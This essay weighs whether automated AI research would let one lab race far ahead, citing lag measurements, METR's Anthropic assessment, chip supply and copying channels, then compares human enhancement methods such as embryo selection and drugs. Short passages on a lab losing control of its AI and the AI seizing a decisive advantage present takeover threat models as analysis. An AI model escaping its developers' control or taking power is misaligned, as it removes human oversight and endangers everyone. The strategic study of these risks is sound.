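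In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single level of AI brings domination. They suggest that an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. They also cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that AI will not quickly bring military dominance. If military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, a leader would first need the factories to make them.

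### Rivals may not wait

A project about to gain a decisive advantage would give its rivals a strong reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can threaten a rival state's survival. The rival would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. A huge government project in the American desert, for example, would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. A state that expected sabotage would not start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

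*Demonstrating Restraint* uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that a country with such an advantage would undermine another's survival. Foreign governments might fear this whatever the leading country said, even if it planned no conquest.

States do sometimes attack a dangerous project, but they have been much more reluctant when the target was a great power. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq could not retaliate in kind. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. No one carried out either plan, and both countries built their bombs.

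Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could slow a leader but not stop AI for good, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre. The threat of sabotage could also become less stable if a project's defences improved until only missiles could stop it, because a rival would then have to choose between accepting the project's success and risking a nuclear war. A government could also attack an ordinary data centre, mistakenly believing that it was training a dangerous system. A rival could instead steal the leader's model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies cannot yet prevent theft by a determined state and are unlikely to be able to soon.

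### The leader may lose control

The leader may be in more danger from its own AI than from its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed, designing their own successors. They think that running this process at full speed with today's safeguards would likely lead to a loss of control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that an intelligence explosion might not give a country a decisive strategic advantage, even if it put the country far ahead of every rival, because the country would also have to stay in control of its AI. A faster explosion would widen the lead but leave less time for safety work.

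They use a simple table of payoffs to show how the case for racing weakens if winning might not bring a decisive advantage. At first, a state that races alone gets 4, while each state gets 3 if neither races. They then lower the 4 to 3 to allow for that chance, so racing alone is no longer better than mutual restraint. The numbers only illustrate an order of preference. Even in the revised table, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

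If the people who built the AI lost control of it, they would lose their advantage, but a singleton could still form because the AI might take that advantage for itself. This was one of the outcomes that worried Kokotajlo in 2019.

### Waiting for experiments

A very capable AI might still be slowed by the time physical experiments take. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that look for improvements by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were fast, as in software.

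Intelligence helped most when good ideas were rare. An agent that picked out the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and guessed the rest of the time, was up to 8.9 times as fast as one that picked it out 10 percent of the time. When most ideas were good, it was only 1.8 times as fast, since guessing worked almost as well.

The slow result mostly follows from the setup, because Luuk made the slow tests take 100 times as long as the fast ones. A real superintelligence might design more informative experiments or run thousands at once. Still, existing knowledge will not always be enough, and some delay seems unavoidable when a project has to build and test new equipment.

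Luuk didn't model competition between projects, but the Lag-Attack-Defense model shows how slow experiments could affect a lead. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the first AI was almost certain to prevail. If physical work made both attack and defence take 100 times as long, the second AI's defence would be ready after 360 days, before the 600-day attack was complete, and it would survive. If defence takes longer than attack, though, slowing both by the same factor leaves the leader ahead.

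Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains, where tests can run at computer speed. Another exception is a dangerous capability that already exists but is weakly controlled, because an AI that gained access to it would not have to invent or build anything.

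## How large are the leads now, and what do they rest on?

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a 60-day lead made the first AI almost certain to win when an attack took 6 days. The leading AI companies of 2026 may be less than 60 days apart.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic posted its own refutation as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the idea did not come from OpenAI's publication. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture.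 Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) explained that the problem had been open since the late 1970s.

The coincidences are good evidence that the two companies are close, but they do not measure the gap. A company with a finished proof can hold it back for weeks, then rush to publish when a rival does. A proof is also a pass-or-fail test, so two models that both pass may still be far apart on harder problems.

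The companies also score close together on broader measures. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model just behind them, the closest Google had been to the front since February.

### How far behind are the followers?

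Among the followers, outsiders can best measure open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best of these models are Chinese. The usual way to measure their lag is to take the best open model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it.

Using this method, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so chips alone do not determine who follows most closely.

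Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts Epoch's average at about four months. It also calculates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell by half and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3.

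The lag also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. In June, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on one popular index, and it reached zero on the date in the title. He did not believe this forecast, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is also from 3 December.

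Mozilla's data allow a similar extrapolation. The task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, so at these rates they would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that a single set of benchmarks is unsuitable for comparing models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once all good models pass a test, trailing models appear level with leading models that have moved on to work the test does not cover.

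Even so, a stable lag of three to seven months limits how far ahead anyone can get with models sold to the public. A newcomer with enough chips can download Kimi and start from there. But catching up completely could take longer than the measured lag, because copying slows as the gap closes.

### Twice the old pace

The clearest sign of possible divergence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

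The figure is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

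The question for a local takeoff is whether Anthropic has sped up alone. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. This could mean that rivals have accelerated less, but METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.4 therefore does not measure how fast OpenAI or Google is moving.

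The ties on the public index are more informative. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate over twelve months. A rival that began level and kept to the old rate would have ended the year behind by about eleven months of progress at that rate. But OpenAI shared first place in October 2026, so it must have accelerated too, unless it began the year well ahead or Anthropic was keeping much better models to itself.

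*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects what companies have disclosed about their own use of AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google in almost all work that involves writing code. The feedback loop has therefore begun in at least three companies at about the same time.

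AI progress has already sped up once without leaving one company alone in the lead. The best score by any laboratory has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, and other companies had their own within months. However, this acceleration came mainly from a new training method, not from automated research.

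### Models that nobody outside can test

Comparisons of public models leave out any models the companies haven't released. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones.

Suppose a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it. A follower three months behind the company's public model is then seven months behind its internal one, unless the follower is also withholding a model. Two companies with equally capable public models could have very different internal ones if one withholds more. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are some evidence against a large private gap, because Anthropic's, at least, came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI matched the result.

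Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's recent internal models make it untenable to claim that capability jumped once and the pace otherwise stayed the same, though one could argue this from the public models alone. In his view, the internal models also raise an earlier estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

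A company can misjudge its own position even when it has all the data. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which includes a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

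In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, so a rival reading it would learn even less. Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things that its rivals don't know and could use. A local fast takeoff requires this kind of advantage, but the redactions don't show how large Anthropic's lead is, because a company might protect a two-month lead as closely as a two-year one.

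Laboratories sometimes disclose such data. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories could use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Loss is an incomplete measure of who is ahead because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two companies with the same loss could be selling very different products.

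### Is the speedup coming from AI or from chips?

The source of Anthropic's acceleration affects how easily others can match it. Competitors can buy more chips if those are the source, but if the acceleration comes from better AI researchers, Anthropic's lead may help it get further ahead.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, favours the second explanation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive Anthropic's staff must have become. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently training uses that power. If only efficiency improves faster, its rate of improvement must more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if efficiency normally supplies 60 percent of progress, it must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty,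 Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

Finding these improvements takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. With computing power fixed, a speedup of two to three times then requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The agreement is interesting but not very strong evidence, since her result could easily have been five or twenty, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

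Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out an obvious response. More productive researchers make each extra chip for experiments more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to add chips. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so tripling labour alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. Once he accounts for the additional research chips, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

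METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about the chips that run experiments. It is reasonable, and the public evidence is not enough to confirm it or rule it out. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage depends less on its AI and more on a resource its largest competitors also have.

Tom Davidson of Forethought writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the assessment made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but made him only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. A doubling of speed rules out the view that computing power already tightly limits research, but it could still become a limit later, when AI labour is abundant and there are too few chips to test every idea.

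He also mentions algorithms that work well only at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer is one of these, with large gains in big training runs and fairly small gains in small ones. Even if everyone has such a method, most of the benefit can go to whoever has the most chips.

### Software, chip design and chip production

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought describes three ways AI can improve AI. AI could develop better software (including algorithms, training data and training methods), design better chips, or help produce more chips by running and building factories. An intelligence explosion might involve software alone, software and chip design, or all three.

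A software explosion could stay inside one company, without any supplier knowing, because the company already has the chips, the code and the AI that improves the code. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

AI already helps to design chips, but most chip designers depend on another firm to make them. This dependence gives the manufacturer some bargaining power, and competitors have time to catch up while the manufacturer sets up production and delivers the chips.

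An explosion in chip production would involve many countries. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which need Dutch machines and Japanese materials. Expanding this supply chain severalfold would also take mines, power stations and construction workers. The leading AI company would have to trade with most of the industrial world, and its suppliers could sell to its rivals or demand a share of the gains. A local software explosion could therefore become a shared industrial one, unless the leader first used its temporary advantage to take control of the supply chain.

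Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can perform that many in about a month. Several companies own more chips than that, so compute for the final training run is not what keeps them from building a leading model.

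However, Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. A follower that learns an algorithm from someone else skips most of those experiments, so it needs far fewer chips than the company that discovered it.

This helps explain how Chinese companies have stayed close. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the United States, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites rather than the countries' total capacity, but a hardware gap that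 large would be hard to reconcile with a capability lag of only three months if Chinese companies had to discover everything themselves.

Shared hardware better explains why the American companies are close together. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of their AI chips, whoever designed them, and a new generation reaches the large buyers at around the same time.

A shortage of chips could slow a project much more if research is automated. Suppose a project has 7 percent of its rival's chips but equally good human researchers. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, the project advances at 26 percent of its rival's speed (the square root of 0.07). If AIs do all the research, labour also depends on chips, so the project has only 7 percent as much of both and advances at 7 percent of its rival's speed.

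The real penalty would probably be smaller, because very large numbers of AI researchers would duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If AI as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A company with 7 percent of OpenAI's chips would still have 1.4 million, and it is unclear how much useful work the other 18.6 million would add.

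### How copying happens now

The most open channel is publication. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it had trained R1 to reason. The model attempted problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and learned from which attempts succeeded. The leading American companies seldom publish that much about their best models.

A follower can also train on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. The follower buys access to the stronger model, asks it a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce good answers from scratch. The follower gets a better product but doesn't learn how the rival built the stronger model, so its research programme doesn't necessarily improve. Companies forbid distillation in their terms of use, but a customer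 collecting training data can look much like any other heavy user.

Distillation works only on models that the follower can query. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models for internal use, whether for safety or for advantage, followers cannot distill them. Limited access may also partly explain why open models are further behind in cybersecurity, since companies restrict what their public models will do there. It is equally possible that developers of open models have put less work into cybersecurity.

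An engineer who moves to a competitor brings knowledge that papers and model outputs don't contain, such as which ideas failed, how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted, and what the former employer was planning. Anthropic started with such knowledge, since a group of OpenAI employees left to found it in 2021. Contracts can stop engineers from taking files, but not from remembering which approaches failed. These moves do more to keep American companies close to each other than to help Chinese ones, because it is easier to change employers within a country than to move to another one.

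Releasing a model's weights spreads capability most completely, because recipients get the trained model itself. But developers usually withhold the training data, so recipients can use and modify the model more easily than they can build the next one.

### Can copying keep up with automated research?

The largest recent review of the evidence, by Chan and colleagues, concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is possible but not established. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They examine what might prevent such an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find, experiments may need more chips or data than a company has, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They find that a company could plausibly overcome all of these obstacles.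 Like Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate they cite, they think AI does not yet raise productivity enough to set off an explosion, though it is probably getting close.

Their estimate of returns helps compare the speed of research with the speed of copying. It uses historical data from three fields of AI research, where the average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The formula r = 1 + λ − β then gives an exponent of 1.39, so research would speed itself up once AIs did all of it. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. Each further doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

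At first, the leader's proportional lead over a follower with the same returns would grow unless copying alone were fast enough to halve a small gap in about a year. After the tenfold acceleration, copying would have to be fast enough to halve it in about five weeks. Distillation by automated systems might be that fast, but hiring and publication would not be.

The exponent is very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the range of plausible values includes returns too low for any acceleration. Chan and colleagues warn that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to that growth. The average λ is above 1, which supports this suspicion, since duplicated work should keep it at or below 1.

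Most measurements so far suggest a competitive takeoff. Two companies have reached the same mathematical results within days of each other, three have similar scores on general benchmarks, and anyone can download a model that is about three months behind the best public one. Anthropic's acceleration is not yet evidence against this, because OpenAI has publicly kept pace with it.

The evidence for a local takeoff is mostly about what could happen next. Companies are withholding stronger models and better methods, which slows copying just as automation speeds up research. Chips are becoming more important as AIs take over the research, and they are very unevenly distributed between countries. These trends favour a small group of American companies over everyone else, but it is less clear that they favour any one company within the group. To tell whether one of them is pulling ahead of the others,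 someone would have to measure OpenAI and Google, including their unreleased models, the way METR measured Anthropic.

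## How quickly could human intelligence be raised?

Anthropic appears to have doubled the pace at which it improves its models in about a year. No known method raises human intelligence that quickly. Drugs work within an hour but have very little effect. Changes to embryos might have a much larger effect, but it would take decades to matter. Comparing these methods with AI requires knowing the size of the gain, the delay before it reaches researchers, and the generation time.

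Most studies measure gains in IQ points. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145. IQ is a rank in a population converted to a scale, so a score of 200 has no clear meaning, and nobody knows how much more research a person would do with ten extra points.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs in the laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb at a time. Each embryo inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. A laboratory can read the DNA from a few cells of each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants that researchers estimate from the DNA and test results of very large numbers of adults. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

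How much this helps depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts. The best of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten is 1.54 above it, the best of 100 is 2.51 and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. If V is the share of the differences in IQ that a score explains through a child's own genes, the expected gain is

gain = 15 × √(V/2) × i

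where i is one of those four numbers. V is halved because siblings differ genetically only half as much as the population does. V must also leave out whatever the score has picked up about families. A variant that is common among well-off parents will predict high test results partly because of the homes their children grow up in, and embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home.

The best-known estimate comes from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the IQs of a couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the score captures all of this variation. The table compares their results with the formula's results for weaker scores.

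| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | V = 14 percent | V = 4.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 13 | 7.6 |

The two lower values of V come from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev. A large study of siblings estimated that a score of this kind could explain at most 14 percent, and the best public score explained 4.9 percent. With the 14 percent figure, Gusev's simulation also gave a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. For comparison, when a person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two results differ by 8 points on average. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) had already estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then.

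The ceiling may be higher than 14 percent. The sibling study relied partly on short tests, and a noisy test makes genes look less important than they are. At least one company reports that, after correcting for this noise, its score explains about 20 percent of the differences in underlying ability within families. At that level, choosing among ten embryos would gain about 7 points. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't check the figure. Scores also predict less well for people whose ancestors are not European, because most of the data come from Europeans.

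Making polygenic scores more accurate raises the expected gain from embryo selection much more than adding embryos does. A score that explains four times as much of the variance in intelligence doubles the gain. To double it by adding embryos alone, a couple with ten embryos would need almost 600.

Few couples have as many as ten embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, puts the typical number at around five, and some of these are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. If the best embryo is lost, the parents have to use the second best. With the best genetic score available in 2016, the simple calculation gave a gain of about 3 IQ points from ten embryos, but a model of real patients that included these losses gave only 0.4 to 0.7. Genetic scores have improved since then, but embryos are still lost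 in these ways.

### What companies sell

In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen as an embryo by polygenic score, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. By early 2026, four firms were selling embryo scoring, according to Martschenko and Trejo (2026): Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Nucleus scores intelligence, though not all of the others do. It charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos, as Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*.

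Nucleus says its newest model can find a gap of 14 IQ points between the worst embryo and the best. Parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo, about halfway between the two, so the gain is nearer 7 points. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the gain at about 5. In September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics should not offer polygenic testing yet. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that other professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, though scientists are divided.

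The oldest people whose parents chose them this way are still small children, so nobody has tested them as adults. As the nearest substitute, researchers have applied the scores to families whose children have already grown up, using height, which is easier to predict than IQ. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in seven of 28 families and shorter than the family average in five. These were large families, so guessing would have found the tallest child less often, but a couple choosing one embryo could easily be disappointed.

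A small rise in a group's average IQ can have a larger effect at the extremes. If the average rises by 5 points and the spread stays the same, the share scoring above 145 rises from one in 740 to about one in 260. This is why Steve Hsu, a founder of Genomic Prediction, could pitch embryo selection to parents as a threefold better chance of getting a child into MIT. But only about 2 percent of American babies come from IVF. If all of those babies gained 5 points, the average for everyone born that year would rise by a tenth of a point, and the number scoring above 145 would rise by less than 4 percent.

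### Lab-grown eggs and repeated selection

The number of eggs limits selection, and hormone treatment cannot safely produce many more. Biologists are trying to get around this limit by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into eggs, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. One couple could then have hundreds of embryos. With 500 embryos and a V of 14 to 20 percent, the formula gives a gain of 12 to 14 IQ points. Under Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, a perfect polygenic score would give a gain of about 23.

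Lab-grown eggs have produced healthy young in mice, but the method is at an early stage in humans. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University took a shortcut by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and making the eggs discard half of the chromosomes. About 9 percent of the 82 resulting eggs grew into six-day embryos after fertilisation, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. Herasight considers lab-grown eggs a priority because each IVF cycle yields so few embryos, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

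If biologists could make both eggs and sperm from stem cells, they could pick the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Carl Shulman described this in 2009, and *Iterated embryo selection* notes that it would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of one childhood. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130, with diminishing returns.

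Those are upper limits under favourable assumptions, including perfect polygenic scores. Real scores come from people in the ordinary range, so nobody knows whether the small effects would still add up in a person with far more of the favourable variants than anyone has ever had. Some variants might harm health in such combinations. Repeated selection would also mix the genes of many donors, so the child might be barely related to the parents. The timing is hard to predict, as human cloning seemed close for decades and still hasn't happened. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the first such embryos would cost $1 million to $100 million and that the technology is more than ten years away, but it notes that there is no trend on which to base such forecasts.

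### Editing genes

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain does not depend on how many embryos a couple has. But it requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, which selection does not. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect themselves but lie near variants that do. Selection can still use them because an embryo inherits long stretches of DNA that contain both, but editing only the variants without an effect would not raise intelligence.

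Each useful variant also adds only a fraction of an IQ point, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits, and each edit could damage the DNA somewhere else. Single edits are already possible. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos that became twin girls in 2018, to try to make them resistant to HIV, and went to prison for it. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare liver disease with an edit designed for him alone, though it changed only his liver cells, so he can't pass it on to his children.

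In animals, changing one gene can sometimes have a larger effect. For example, MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reports that mice with extra activity in a gene called NR2B had better memory than any other mice. No one has found a gene with such a large effect on human intelligence, and large genetic studies would probably have detected a common one. *How to Make Superbabies* predicts that engineered children will be able to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which has a commercial interest in selection, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

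### Waiting for a child to grow up

With all these methods, the children must grow up before they can do research, and better biology will not remove that delay. A child conceived in 2027 turns 22 in about 2050 and might begin research then. A doctorate would take until about 2055, and many scientists do their best work a decade later. Even a prodigy who started at 16 would not begin until about 2044.

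Methods that do not exist yet would take longer, because the technology has to be developed first. If clinics could offer embryos from lab-grown eggs in 2035, the first of those children would start working in research in about 2058. Faster laboratory work, whether through AI or other means, would shorten the wait for the technology but not the roughly 23 years that follow.

If people with enhanced intelligence are to invent the next method of enhancement, each cycle takes 25 to 30 years. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected genetic improvement to become easier as methods improved and later harder as the best options ran out, with the time people take to mature slowing it throughout.

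### Drugs and training

A drug that raised intelligence could immediately benefit adults who already do research. Existing drugs fall well short of the gain of five IQ points per person that Yudkowsky imagined. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined placebo-controlled trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. If these gains carried over fully to IQ, they would be worth 2 or 3 points while the dose lasted.

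These gains may not carry over to hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people such drugs and then a puzzle that involved filling a knapsack with the most valuable items it could hold. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well, and their solutions were no better. The sample was small, but the puzzle is more like research than a test of attention is. The drugs may still be useful for keeping a tired programmer awake, even if they don't make anyone cleverer.

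Bostrom thought that drugs might still offer some easy gains because they had received little attention, but he expected steeply diminishing returns from public health and diet. Diet matters a lot where it is poor. Severe iodine deficiency in a region lowers children's IQ scores by around ten points, and iodised salt prevents the deficiency. But almost nobody working at an AI laboratory has a dietary deficiency to correct.

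People who practise a memory game get better at the game. A few early experiments suggested that their general reasoning improved too, but this wider benefit mostly disappeared in later trials where the comparison group practised something else. By contrast, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. But researchers have usually had about twenty years of education already, and another year in class would take them away from research for a year.

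### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface could in principle give an adult new abilities without a twenty-year wait. In current devices, electrodes record neural activity and software translates it into commands. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024. Within months he could choose targets on a screen at 8 bits per second, a record for such an interface. Neuralink's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

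Speech implants have also so far restored lost abilities without taking anyone past the level of a healthy person. Willett and colleagues (2023) recorded from the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, and their software turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) later reached about 97 percent accuracy with another patient, at a slower pace. People in conversation speak at roughly 150 words per minute.

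More electrodes will raise the data rates, but it is less clear that this would help people think. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculate that human behaviour carries about ten bits a second, whatever the task. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries only about one bit because the letters before it make it easy to guess. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to memorise one of about 4 × 10^19 arrangements, which is 65 bits. A champion does this in about 5.5 seconds, at a rate of about 12 bits a second.

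The senses take in about a billion bits a second. If Zheng and Meister are right, the bottleneck is somewhere between perception and action, and a faster connection between brain and computer would not remove it. A researcher with a screen and a keyboard can already receive far more information than she can absorb and communicate nearly every decision she can make.

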